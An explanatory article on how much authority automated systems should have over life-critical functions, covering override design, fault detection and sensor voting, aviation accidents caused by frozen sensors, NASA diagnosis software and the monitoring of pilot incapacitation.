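# Automated control of life-critical functions: monitoring, authority and human override

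## What it means to give a machine control of life-critical functions

Automated control of life-critical functions is the use of machines to run equipment on which people's survival depends, and sometimes to take control of that equipment from the people in charge of it. Examples include a spacecraft's air supply, an airliner's flight controls, a train's brakes and a nuclear reactor's cooling. Engineers automated parts of all of these long ago, but people still disagree about how much such a system should do without a person's approval and whether a person should always be able to stop it.

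A crewed spacecraft that starts to lose cabin pressure shows the range of possible answers. Suppose the computer has traced the leak to one module, and that shutting a hatch would seal it off. The computer could:

- warn the crew that pressure is falling, and leave the rest to them;
- advise them to shut that hatch;
- shut the hatch once a crew member consents;
- announce that the hatch will shut in thirty seconds, and shut it unless someone vetoes the action;
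- shut the hatch at once, with no possibility of a veto.

The choice matters most when the computer has picked the wrong module, or when somebody is still inside the right one.

On the International Space Station (ISS), software and crew share the response to a rapid leak. According to *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025), when the alarm sounds, software closes the valves that lead overboard, stops the fans and cuts off the automatic gas supply, all without needing anyone's approval. Closing the valves leaves the crew fewer possible sources to check, stopping the fans may let them hear the leak, and cutting off the gas supply lets them measure the true rate of loss. The crew then search for the hole by closing a hatch without latching it and judging where the air is going from the force needed to move the hatch. An earlier engineering paper, *International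 Space Station Automated Safing Responses to Hazardous Atmosphere* (2004), states that the automatic responses exist to help the crew carry out their own response.

How long the crew can go on searching depends on the reserve time. This is the number of minutes left until the pressure reaches 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the level at which critical equipment stops working and the risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, rises. Chen and colleagues give the formula:

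T = P × ln(490 / P) ÷ (dP/dt)

Here P is the present pressure and dP/dt is its rate of change, which is negative in a leak. The logarithm appears because a hole of fixed size lets out less air per minute as the pressure drops. In a cabin at 750 mmHg, which is within the station's normal range, the slowest leak that counts as rapid (0.87 mmHg per minute) leaves about six hours. A leak of 32 mmHg per minute leaves ten minutes, the point at which the procedures require the crew to stop searching, retreat to a known safe location and shut the hatch behind them.

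Six hours is long enough to consult the ground. During a real leak in June 2026, people at mission control ordered five of those aboard to put on their spacesuits and shelter in their docked spacecraft, and later reversed the order, according to Newswav's *What went wrong on the International Space Station and what happens next?* In a much faster leak, a rule requiring a person's consent can use up the minutes the crew need.

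### Authority and the safe state

A system's *authority* covers what it may do without a person's approval and whether a person can stop it. An *override* is a human action that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing, or switches the machine off. A *takeover* is the moment when the machine takes control from a person. A system has *full control*, the greatest degree of authority, when it acts without approval and nobody can stop the action before it takes effect. HAL 9000, the shipboard computer that kills most of the crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a familiar fictional example of a machine in control of life-critical functions.

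Time decides whether an override is real. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Aircraft offer a less obvious case. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) compares designs of flight envelope protection, the software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. Pilots of the Airbus A320 can get past it only by turning off certain flight control computers, whereas pilots of the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 can push through the equivalent limits. The A320's pilots do have an override, then, but one that may come too late if they need it within seconds. (The National Research Council uses the word "authority" more narrowly, for the power to do things that the operator cannot override. That is close to full control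 as defined here.)

Authority also differs from autonomy, at least as space engineers use the word. In its requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA (2023) defines "autonomous" as able to operate independently of any system on Earth. A capsule that its crew fly by hand while out of radio contact is autonomous in this sense, even if its computer has no authority.

How much authority a machine needs depends partly on what happens if it stops. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can stop acting without harm. A train usually has one, because if the controller fails, the brakes can stop the train, which delays the passengers but doesn't hurt them. A railway engineer can therefore treat stopping as the default response to most faults, though there are exceptions, such as a train on fire in a tunnel.

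A life-support system has no such default. People keep using oxygen and breathing out carbon dioxide after the machinery stops, so stopping it is dangerous. The ISS software stops the fans during a leak, but only temporarily, to help the crew find the hole. A reactor falls somewhere between the train and the spacecraft, because control rods can stop the chain reaction but the fuel keeps producing heat and must still be cooled.

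A function with no safe state has to be *fail-operational*, meaning able to keep performing after a fault. The nearest term in NASA's standard is "failure tolerance", the ability to sustain a certain number of failures and still retain capability. Designers usually make a function fail-operational by adding spare units or a second, different way of doing the same job. Both add cost and complexity that a train's brakes can avoid by stopping the train.

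The lack of a safe state also changes what an override has to achieve. A train passenger who distrusts the controller can pull the emergency brake, and the danger normally ends there, but an astronaut who switches off the life-support controller must then do its work. NASA expects a crewed spacecraft to perform the functions that keep people alive without help from the crew or the ground, and tells designers to consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. It also requires that the crew be able to override higher-level software, including software that starts an abort. This override is required only when the change to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophic event, so the standard does not rule out full automatic control where the handover would kill people.

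### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for grading a machine's authority comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were then programming such an arm to take a nut off a bolt by itself. An operator could take back control by pulling a stick or pressing a stop button. The scale has ten levels, based on how much of the job people hand to the machine, and later authors condensed it into a short table. For the leaking module, the scale runs as follows.

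| Level | The computer's part | In the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew search and decide alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every hatch the crew could shut |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the three likeliest hatches |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends one hatch |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Shuts the hatch after a crew member accepts |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Shuts the hatch after a thirty-second countdown |
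| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Shuts the hatch and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Shuts the hatch; the crew must query the log |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform | Shuts the hatch; its program settles whether to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and takes no account of the person | Shuts the hatch and accepts no command |

Full control begins at level 7. From there up, the machine has much the same power to act, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person. Level 6 can also become level 7 in practice, if the veto period is shorter than the time a person needs to understand the message. The scale also doesn't account for whether an action can be undone. A computer that closes a valve and then reports it is acting at level 7, and so is one that jettisons a module and then reports it. A crew member may be able to reopen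 the valve, but nobody can recover the module.

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show that a job such as dealing with a leak has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level separately for each stage.

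On the ISS, the level of automation differs by stage. Sensors gather most of the information, although the astronaut Robert Thirsk writes in *Crew response to rapid station depressurization* (2015) that the first clue may be a popping in the eardrums. At the analysis stage, the computer calculates the reserve time without needing anyone's approval, but it has no authority over the decision based on it, which is whether to give up the search and retreat. An autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot has selected has the opposite profile. It moves the controls continuously without needing approval, but it does not choose the altitude.

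A computer with authority only over analysis can still shape a decision that formally belongs to people. If it overestimates the reserve time, a crew that trusts the figure will stay too long. Chen and colleagues report that station crews train to calculate the reserve time themselves, with a hand-held pressure gauge and a watch, in case they have no computer display within reach. Crews can also use this method to check the computer's figure.

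### What the scales cannot tell a designer

The scales describe what a machine may do. Many researchers hoped they would also predict how well people perform alongside it, so that a designer could look up the best level of automation for a given task. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this hope has failed for complex work. They criticize the evidence for it, particularly a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments. Only four of these included participants who were not students, and most took place in laboratories, on tasks that a student could learn in a few hours.

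Jamieson and Skraaning took those four experiments and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full plant simulator. For each experiment they looked at the rank correlation between the degree of automation and the operators' performance on their main task. A value of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that the two showed no consistent relation. The five values were −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The positive result came from airline pilots, and the negative one from military personnel working outside their own speciality. Among the nuclear operators, more automation of procedures went with better awareness of the situation but had no consistent relation to performance or workload.

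The five experiments undermine any confident claim that moving a reactor or a spacecraft up or down the scale will make its operators perform better or worse, but they cannot show that the level of automation makes no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis, and they accept that the predictions may hold for simple work. Several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in ways that do not fit a single scale. Even Sheridan, whom Shneiderman quotes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

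Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ladder because it places human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single line, so that every gain for the machine is a loss for the person. He replaces the line with two axes, one for the amount of automation and one for the amount of human control, and argues that designers should often aim high on both. One of his examples is a surgical robot, which automates a great deal and also gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than a bare hand would. The two axes separate two dangers, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. It had a system that relied on one sensor and could push the nose down, and its makers had neither described the system in the manual nor trained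 pilots to switch to manual override. His remedies for too much human control include the American system that stops train drivers from taking curves too fast.

The objection is sound for a whole job, where a person can set the goals and supervise while the machine handles the details, but it is weaker for a single action with a deadline. Shneiderman himself treats airbags, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as exceptions because they leave no time for a person to intervene, and says that they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. A designer can sometimes give a person more time, for example with an earlier warning, but many life-critical functions can still reach a point where either the machine acts alone or nothing happens.

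The question of authority arises at each stage of a failure. The system first has to detect the failure, then judge whether the crew can still deal with it before taking control or refusing a command. After a takeover, people need the means and the time to override the system. They also need to have kept up with what it is doing, which is hard in jobs that combine, in the words of the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". At the last stage nobody can intervene, because the crew are unconscious or a radio message from Earth would arrive too late. How much authority a machine should have at each stage depends on what tests can establish about it, which depends on whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned its behaviour from data.

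## How the system detects faults in machinery

To respond to a failure, a machine must first detect it in a stream of sensor readings, then work out which part has failed and restore the function that part performed. Engineers call this sequence *fault detection, isolation and recovery*. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, so a controller with the authority to act can respond to a false detection by correctly carrying out a recovery that was not needed.

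### Limits and residuals

The simplest detector is a limit check, which compares one reading with a fixed bound. For example, a leak on the ISS counts as rapid if pressure falls faster than a set rate. Limit checks are easy to program and verify, but they do not account for what the machinery is supposed to be doing. A current of 2 amps may be normal in a running cabin fan, so a limit check that allows it will miss the same current in a fan that the computer has switched off, where it may be a sign of trouble.

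A *residual* deals with this by bringing in a prediction:

r = measured value − value predicted by a model

The model can be as simple as a rule that a fan draws 2 amps when on and none when off, or as elaborate as a simulation of the whole cabin. While the machinery is healthy and the model is accurate, the residual stays close to zero. The system raises an alarm when the size of the residual, |r|, exceeds a threshold. A measurement of 2 amps gives a residual of 2 if the fan should be off, but zero if it should be running.

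A large residual means only that the measurement is far from the model's prediction. The fan may be running when it shouldn't, the current sensor may be faulty, or the model may be wrong.

### Where to set the threshold

All sensors are noisy, so even healthy machinery produces nonzero residuals. With a low threshold, the system detects small faults early but also raises false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses some faults and detects others late.

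A simple calculation illustrates how steep this trade-off can be. Suppose a spacecraft has 2,500 measurements, each made once a second, which is about the size of a NASA system described below. Assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next, and that a fault shifts one measurement by four times the typical size of the noise (four standard deviations).

| Alarm rule | False alarms per day | Readings needed to catch the fault, on average |
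|---|---|---|
| One reading more than 3 standard deviations out | About 583,000 | 1.2 |
| One reading more than 5 standard deviations out | About 124 | 6.3 |
| Three readings in a row more than 3 standard deviations out | About 4 | 4.3 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 removes nearly all the false alarms, but detecting the fault takes about five times as long. Requiring three high readings in a row gives fewer false alarms than the higher threshold and detects the fault sooner, because this fault persists and noise usually doesn't. This rule would miss a fault that came in bursts of one or two readings. It would also do worse on real machinery, where a vibration can disturb many readings in a row.

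The right threshold also depends on what the system does once a reading passes it. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, M the harm done by ignoring a real fault, and F the harm done by acting when nothing is wrong. If acting cures a real fault, the average harm from acting is (1 − p)F and the average harm from doing nothing is pM. Acting is the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If shutting a hatch needlessly does one ninth of the harm of ignoring a leak, the computer should shut it once the probability of a leak passes 10%. If someone might be trapped behind the hatch, the harm of shutting it needlessly is larger, and the computer should require stronger evidence. A false warning does little harm, so a designer can let a system warn people on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it acts.

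### Voting among sensors

When several sensors measure the same quantity, a computer can compare them with each other as well as with a model. The 737 MAX system relied on a single sensor, so it could not compare sensors. If two sensors disagree, the computer can detect a fault but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. With three sensors, it can use *majority voting*, which accepts a value on which at least two sensors agree, or *mid-value selection*, which takes the middle reading. If only one sensor has failed, the middle reading either comes from a working sensor or lies between the two working sensors' readings, no matter how large the failed sensor's error is.

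Majority voting and taking the middle value both depend on no more than one sensor having failed. For example, an aircraft may have three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle rises too far, the wings stall and lose lift. If two sensors have frozen at 4 degrees while the third correctly reads 12, both methods give 4 and reject the only correct sensor.

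Another way to vote is to compare each reading with the average of all three, which here is 6.7 degrees, and reject any reading that differs from it by more than a set threshold. The correct reading is 5.3 degrees from the average and each frozen one is 2.7 degrees from it, so no threshold can reject the frozen sensors and keep the correct one. A threshold between those two distances rejects only the correct sensor, a lower one rejects all three, and a higher one rejects none.

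Designers accept this weakness because two failures at once ought to be very rare. If each of the three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 1 in 33 million. But a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, makes double failures more likely. If 1% of a sensor's failures come from a cause that also disables a second sensor, the chance of a double failure is at least 1 in a million. A fourth identical sensor would help little against a cause that can disable all of them, such as ice.

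### Two frozen sensors on two Airbus flights

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, as flight 888T. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the flight was to check the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea*, by two BEA investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), traces the failure of two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors to a rinse three days earlier, when workers sprayed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into the two sensors, froze during the cruise, and locked them at matching values.

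The flight computers were now receiving two steady readings of about 4 degrees, which were plausible because they had been correct for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same moment and the same angle, according to the BEA findings that James Albright reproduces on his website. The crew then slowed the aircraft, at about 3,000 feet, to check that the computers would prevent a stall. The captain pulled back on the stick and waited for the protection to take effect, but it never did because two sensors still indicated a normal cruise. The third sensor, which still worked, set off the stall warning at 99 knots.

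The flight control system then made a second error. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged, and the system wrongly treated this as a failure of all three air data computers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report. It switched to its most basic mode, which has no protections or automatic trim. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The pilots were shown a message to trim by hand, but nobody did, and at full power the captain could not hold the nose down. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

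One check that did not depend on the vote detected the fault that comparing the sensors had missed. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The frozen sensors made the two estimates disagree, which was in effect a residual, and the computer displayed a message to check the weight. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention the angle of attack.

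The same kind of failure had the opposite effect on Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people on board on 5 November 2014. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, includes an analysis by Airbus. Two sensors froze eight minutes after take-off and went on indicating about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection pushes the nose down when the measured angle exceeds a limit, which falls as the aircraft's speed rises towards the speed of sound. During the climb the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.

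The computers used only the first two sensors as long as neither had failed the comparison with the average. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers therefore responded to a stall that was not happening and commanded the nose down. He pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off after descending about 4,000 feet. A minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the data unit connected to the third sensor, the only sensor still working.

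People also suspected the wrong sensor at first. A fault message on the aircraft was about the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested that the crew look up the three readings and, if necessary, switch off the third unit. The crew did this, but it made no difference. After reviewing the readings, the technicians realised that the first two sensors might have frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so they changed to a mode without this protection, and the crew no longer had to hold the stick back to stay level.

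The frozen readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half, which is a sign of a fault because a healthy sensor vane moves with the air. The German investigators later received analyses in which airlines had searched their flight data for suspiciously constant readings. This check looks at how one sensor behaves over time, so it can catch two sensors that have failed together. It also needs a threshold, because a healthy vane may hardly move in smooth air.

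Regulators responded by requiring changes to both the sensors and the software. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, required airlines to replace certain makes of sensor in the captain's and first officer's positions because they appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than another manufacturer's latest type. The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring new flight computer software, with monitoring designed to better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

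### Failures inside the computers

On Qantas flight 72, the aircraft acted on faulty data from one of three sources even though the other two were correct. The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the three units that supply air and motion data began sending brief, incorrect spikes in every quantity it measured. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* reports that one of the two autopilots disconnected when the spikes started. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

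The computers' filter for bad angle-of-attack data was generally very effective. It failed in one situation, when a single unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, according to the report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Exact timing can matter in such a filter. For example, if a filter ignores a spike by holding the last good value for a fixed period, it can accept a second spike that arrives just as the period ends as a fresh reading.

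The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. Australian Aviation reports that they never established what triggered the spikes. Airbus could still correct the filter because its weakness did not depend on the source of the spikes. According to the ATSB, incorrect data from a single unit does not affect the redesigned filter.

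In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots, which led to urgent work on much of the A320 fleet. Airbus said the following month that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On 28 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to replace certain elevator aileron computers, the type of computer that had rejected the working sensor on the Lufthansa flight. The order matched an earlier one from EASA and affected about 545 US-registered aircraft, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025). A software update fixed the problem on many aircraft. The American airline Frontier had updated all but 16 of its 144 affected aircraft before the deadline at midnight on 29 November, AirlineGeeks reports.

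If Airbus's explanation is right, better sensors would not have prevented the upset. Comparing sensors protects against a faulty sensor, but not against corruption in the computer that uses their readings. Designers need a second computer to check the first for such corruption.

### Finding the failed part and restoring the function

A spacecraft has thousands of parts that can fail, and one failure can set off many alarms. NASA's fault-diagnosis work has concentrated on tracing such alarms to their cause. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that begins with a list of possible failures and a set of tests, and records which failures each test can reveal. When a test fails, the program treats every failure that could explain the result as a possible cause, and it rules out any failure that a passed test would have revealed. If one failure accounts for all the failed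 tests, the program reports it. Otherwise it reports the smallest group of failures that could explain them.

If a cabin fan and a carbon dioxide sensor stop working at the same time, a fault in their shared power switch would explain both alarms, while a broken fan would explain only one. If a lamp on the same switch is still lit, the switch is working, and the fan and the sensor have most likely failed separately.

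NASA engineers built a system of this kind for Orion, the capsule designed to carry astronauts to the Moon, and tested it on data from the capsule's first flight test and on simulated faults. It monitored about 2,500 measurements for signs of about 3,500 kinds of failure, updated its diagnosis once a second and ran on a laptop. Flight controllers judged that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures quickly. A later version covered 5,000 faults and ran on a flight computer. A companion program traced the effects of each failure and identified any function that one more failure would disable. This matters for a fail-operational function, because a system that has used up its spares may still seem to work normally.

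Recovery is the step at which diagnosis turns into authority. Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft Habitat*, describe a test in which software ran a simulated space habitat with no crew on board. Three flight computers ran identical software, and the system compared their commands so that corrupted data from one would not get through. (This comparison gives no protection against an error in the software itself, since all three copies would contain it.) A separate controller managed the electrical power. When it detected a stuck switch, a failed sensor or a short circuit, it:

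1. rerouted power to the equipment with the highest priority;
2. calculated how much energy was left;
3. switched off lower-priority equipment if the batteries could not supply everything;
4. reported the fault to the program in charge of the habitat, which drew up a new schedule.

The managing program sent the power controller an updated list of priorities every five minutes, for choosing what to shut off if a fault occurred. The software performed as intended in all eight scenarios, which covered both normal operation and faults. That is encouraging for a system with nobody on board to correct it, but the engineers wrote the scenarios and knew what the software was meant to recognise.

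### Faults that nobody modelled

A diagnosis program can identify only the failures on its list. Suppose water leaks onto the connectors of the fan and the carbon dioxide sensor and stops both, but this failure is not on the list. The program finds the same pattern of test results as before and reports that the two units have failed separately. The crew replace both, and the leak ruins the replacements. An unlisted fault may therefore produce a clear but wrong diagnosis, which is more dangerous than an unexplained alarm if the system has the authority to act on that diagnosis.

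Learned anomaly detection is meant to work without a list of anticipated faults. One NASA program that Frank describes sorts recordings of normal operation into clusters of readings that tend to occur together. It measures how far each new set of readings lies from the nearest cluster. An extension of the program calculates how improbable that distance would be among the normal recordings, and declares an anomaly if it is too improbable. Such a program can detect that a pump is drawing slightly more current than usual for its flow rate, even if both values are within their limits and no engineer anticipated the combination.

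The program still has a threshold, with the same tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms. It can also raise false alarms over harmless activity that never occurred in the recordings, because such activity can look as unusual as a fault. Detecting an anomaly doesn't show which part failed or what to do about it.

Astronauts on the ISS used anomaly detection with a machine that measures the purity of their water, during a seven-month trial of software that helped them manage the machine without mission control. The anomaly alerts did not lead to any direct action, the crews generally disregarded them, and NASA left the method out of its later demonstrations. The crew and the software together managed the machine successfully 88% of the time, but this figure also covers planning and diagnosis. Frank gives no separate detection or false-alarm rate for the method, so the trial shows that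 the alerts were of little use to the crew but not how accurate they were.

The crews readily followed the software's other recommendations. Frank considers this trust risky because the software is only as good as the knowledge its engineers put into it, which comes largely from measurements made before the flight.

A system can sometimes recover from a fault without identifying what has failed, as when a train stops. After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told A320-family crews who faced the same symptoms to switch off two of the three air data units. The computers then change to a mode without stall protection, whichever sensors have frozen, so the pilots don't have to work out which readings are false. This remedy is quick, but it works only because the pilots can fly the aircraft without the protection. A life-support controller would need its own backup, preferably one that doesn't depend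 on the same sensors.

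## How the system judges whether the crew can still act

When the stall protection on the Lufthansa flight went wrong, the crew were the backup. A controller can leave a problem to people only if they are fit to deal with it, so it may have to detect when the crew can't act as well as when the machinery fails. A warning on the instrument panel is useless if the pilot is unconscious, but taking over needlessly from a pilot who is well can create a new danger.

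Monitoring a pilot involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms as monitoring a fan, but a pilot's normal behaviour is much harder to predict. A running fan draws a known current, whereas a healthy pilot may talk, eat, study a chart or sit still for ten minutes during cruise.

EASA commissioned a study of this problem after aircraft manufacturers approached it about letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this arrangement extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), and calls flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing single-pilot operations (SiPO). In both cases, a pilot flying alone has nobody alongside to notice that something is wrong. The study ran from 2022 to 2025. Its researchers, most of them from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, reviewed possible monitors, surveyed thousands of pilots and observed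 crews in flight simulators.

### Partial or total, subtle or obvious

*Incapacitation* is a crew member's partial or total inability to do the task. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), part of the EASA study, classifies it by how much of the job the person can still do and how easily somebody else can notice the problem.

| | Obvious | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
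| **Total** | An epileptic seizure | Falling asleep upright while the autopilot flies |
| **Partial** | Stomach cramps that leave the pilot able to talk and hand over | Early hypoxia, with slow reactions and poor judgement |

A pilot's condition can move from one part of the table to another. Hypoxia may begin by slightly slowing a pilot's thinking and end in unconsciousness, while a stroke can come without warning. When the onset is gradual, pilots can sometimes report their own condition, but subtle incapacitation may also take away the judgement they need to recognise it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, describes a particularly difficult case in which the pilot is disoriented or obstinate "while physically able and vocally responsive".

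Airline pilots learn to strongly suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages, or to one while the aircraft is deviating significantly from its normal flight profile. The deviation works like a residual, so the pilot can act on less evidence from the conversation.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

Studies define incapacitation differently, and airlines do not systematically report partial cases. For medical incapacitation in flight, Roelen and colleagues cite DeJohn and colleagues (2004) on American airline pilots. The main text of the Roelen paper gives the rate as up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, but its conclusion gives 0.45 per 10 million.

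They also give estimates for sudden and complete incapacitation, which becomes more likely with age.

| Age | Lower estimate, per 100 million flight hours | Upper estimate, per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 45–54 | 1 | 52 |
| 55–64 | 6 | 104 |
| 65–74 | 16 | 163 |

The lower estimates come from the general population's death rate from cardiovascular disease and the upper ones from its rate of hospital admission, with a reduction because airline pilots have lower mortality. The upper estimates are 10 to 50 times the lower ones, so the table shows the trend with age more reliably than the rate at any one age.

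Medical examinations cannot prevent most in-flight incapacitations. Between 50% and 70% come from problems an examiner cannot predict, such as stomach upsets, headaches and blocked ears. Roelen and colleagues also estimate that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots fear losing their licences if they mention them.

The study's online survey, in late 2023, produced 6,300 usable responses from European pilots. On average, they reported:

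- noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague once per 435 flight hours;
- taking control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation once per 1,667 hours;
- taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation once per 10,000 hours.

The last figure is more than 200 times the higher of the two rates cited from DeJohn. Pilots who had seen an incapacitation may have been more likely to answer, and respondents were recalling events from their whole careers. A few very high answers also raised the averages, and the questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation. But pilots could report only what they had noticed, so the survey may have missed many subtle cases.

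The survey gives a better idea of the problems a monitor would encounter. Of the 4,161 classifiable answers, 39% mentioned fatigue, 28% gastroenteritis and 14% infectious disease. Many pilots said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. A monitor designed only to detect heart attacks would therefore miss most of what pilots describe.

The type of incapacitation also determines how reliably the monitor must detect it. Roelen and colleagues class failure to detect incapacitation as "major", which under certification rules means it should happen no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. If this limit applies to incapacitations that occur and go unnoticed, no monitor would be needed to meet it for sudden collapse, which happens at most about once per million hours in pilots under 65. At the survey's rate for subtle incapacitation, however, the monitor could miss no more than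 about one case in 230.

### Body signals

A heart monitor can detect the most extreme form of incapacitation, a stopped heart. Chest electrodes give the most accurate signal, but pilots would find them intrusive, and even talking can disturb the reading. Wristbands are more comfortable but less accurate. A camera can estimate the pulse from infrared images of the face if the pilot faces it and the lighting is suitable. With any of these sensors, a lost signal can look like a stopped heart. A heart monitor can also fail to detect that a pilot is asleep or confused, because the heart is still beating. Changes in heart rhythm give some indication of stress and fatigue, but interpreting them requires a baseline recording of about five minutes at rest, and other influences can distort them.

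Eye trackers are better suited to detecting drowsiness. They measure how often and how long the pilot blinks, and the percentage of time the eyelids cover the eyes. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally drooping eyelids all interfere with the measurement, and a fixed camera cannot capture the eyes when the pilot turns away. These measures can also miss disorientation, because a disoriented pilot's eyes may be wide open.

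Brain activity is a more direct sign of whether the crew can still act. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and can distinguish a concentrating person from one who is dozing or asleep. Medical devices may have 64 electrodes or more, usually with gel under each, although newer devices fit a few electrodes into headphones. The electromagnetic fields common in a cockpit tend to disturb the signal. Another method uses infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood supply. It is more robust but responds slowly, because blood flow changes slowly.

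Hospitals use many of these sensors, but their patients lie still and have staff nearby. According to Roelen and colleagues, a sensitive setting produces many false warnings, while a less sensitive one may give no reliable alarm until the pilot has been asleep, or dead, for several minutes. They found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

European data protection rules and national laws on medical confidentiality may prohibit airlines from monitoring vital signs with medical devices. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that pilots would accept only non-invasive monitors, which excludes electrodes for the heart and brain. These limits leave mainly cameras and methods that track what the pilot does.

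### Activity on the controls

Some aircraft already monitor their pilots' use of switches. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor registers actions on several cockpit panels and on the radio microphone switches. If nobody touches any of them for a set time, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". The system suppresses this message below 20,000 feet, during a climb and when the flaps are out.

In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar monitor that gave a visual alert after a period of inactivity and a sound after another minute of inactivity. Cabon and colleagues (2003) tested it with 28 pilots on 28 flights. They found that control inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably, and that the monitor might also need to measure eye movements.

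Inactivity is hard to interpret because a healthy pilot has little to do in the cruise. If the timer allows 20 minutes of inactivity, a pilot who collapses just after pressing a button will go undetected for 20 minutes. A shorter timer will detect the collapse sooner but interrupt healthy pilots more often. Software could also look for illogical inputs, such as a heading that leads away from the route, but it cannot detect confusion until the pilot acts on it.

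An automated system can act on a less certain diagnosis of incapacity if the vehicle has a safe state, such as being stopped. Some expensive cars take control and come to a safe stop if the driver has not used the steering wheel or pedals for a set time. The nearest equivalent in aviation is emergency autoland, which Garmin sells for light aircraft. It can also respond to a lack of pilot activity.

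### Prompts that must be answered

Prompting the pilot to respond reduces the uncertainty about whether they can still act. Railways use this method in the "dead man's switch", which drivers must operate regularly. If a driver doesn't, a warning sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the brakes stop the train.

This safeguard failed in 2003 at Waterfall, Australia. When a train driver became incapacitated, his weight held the dead-man pedal in position, so the device continued to register an active driver and did not apply the brakes. Roelen and colleagues cite the accident as an example of a switch that can remain active when its operator is incapacitated, a risk they associate particularly with foot pedals.

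A switch that the operator must press and release avoids this weakness, but the repeated movement can injure muscles and joints, and drivers may learn to make it automatically, without paying attention. Having the pilot answer a question would test more of the pilot's thinking than pressing a button does, but it would also interrupt the pilot's work, and a pilot with poor judgement might still answer correctly.

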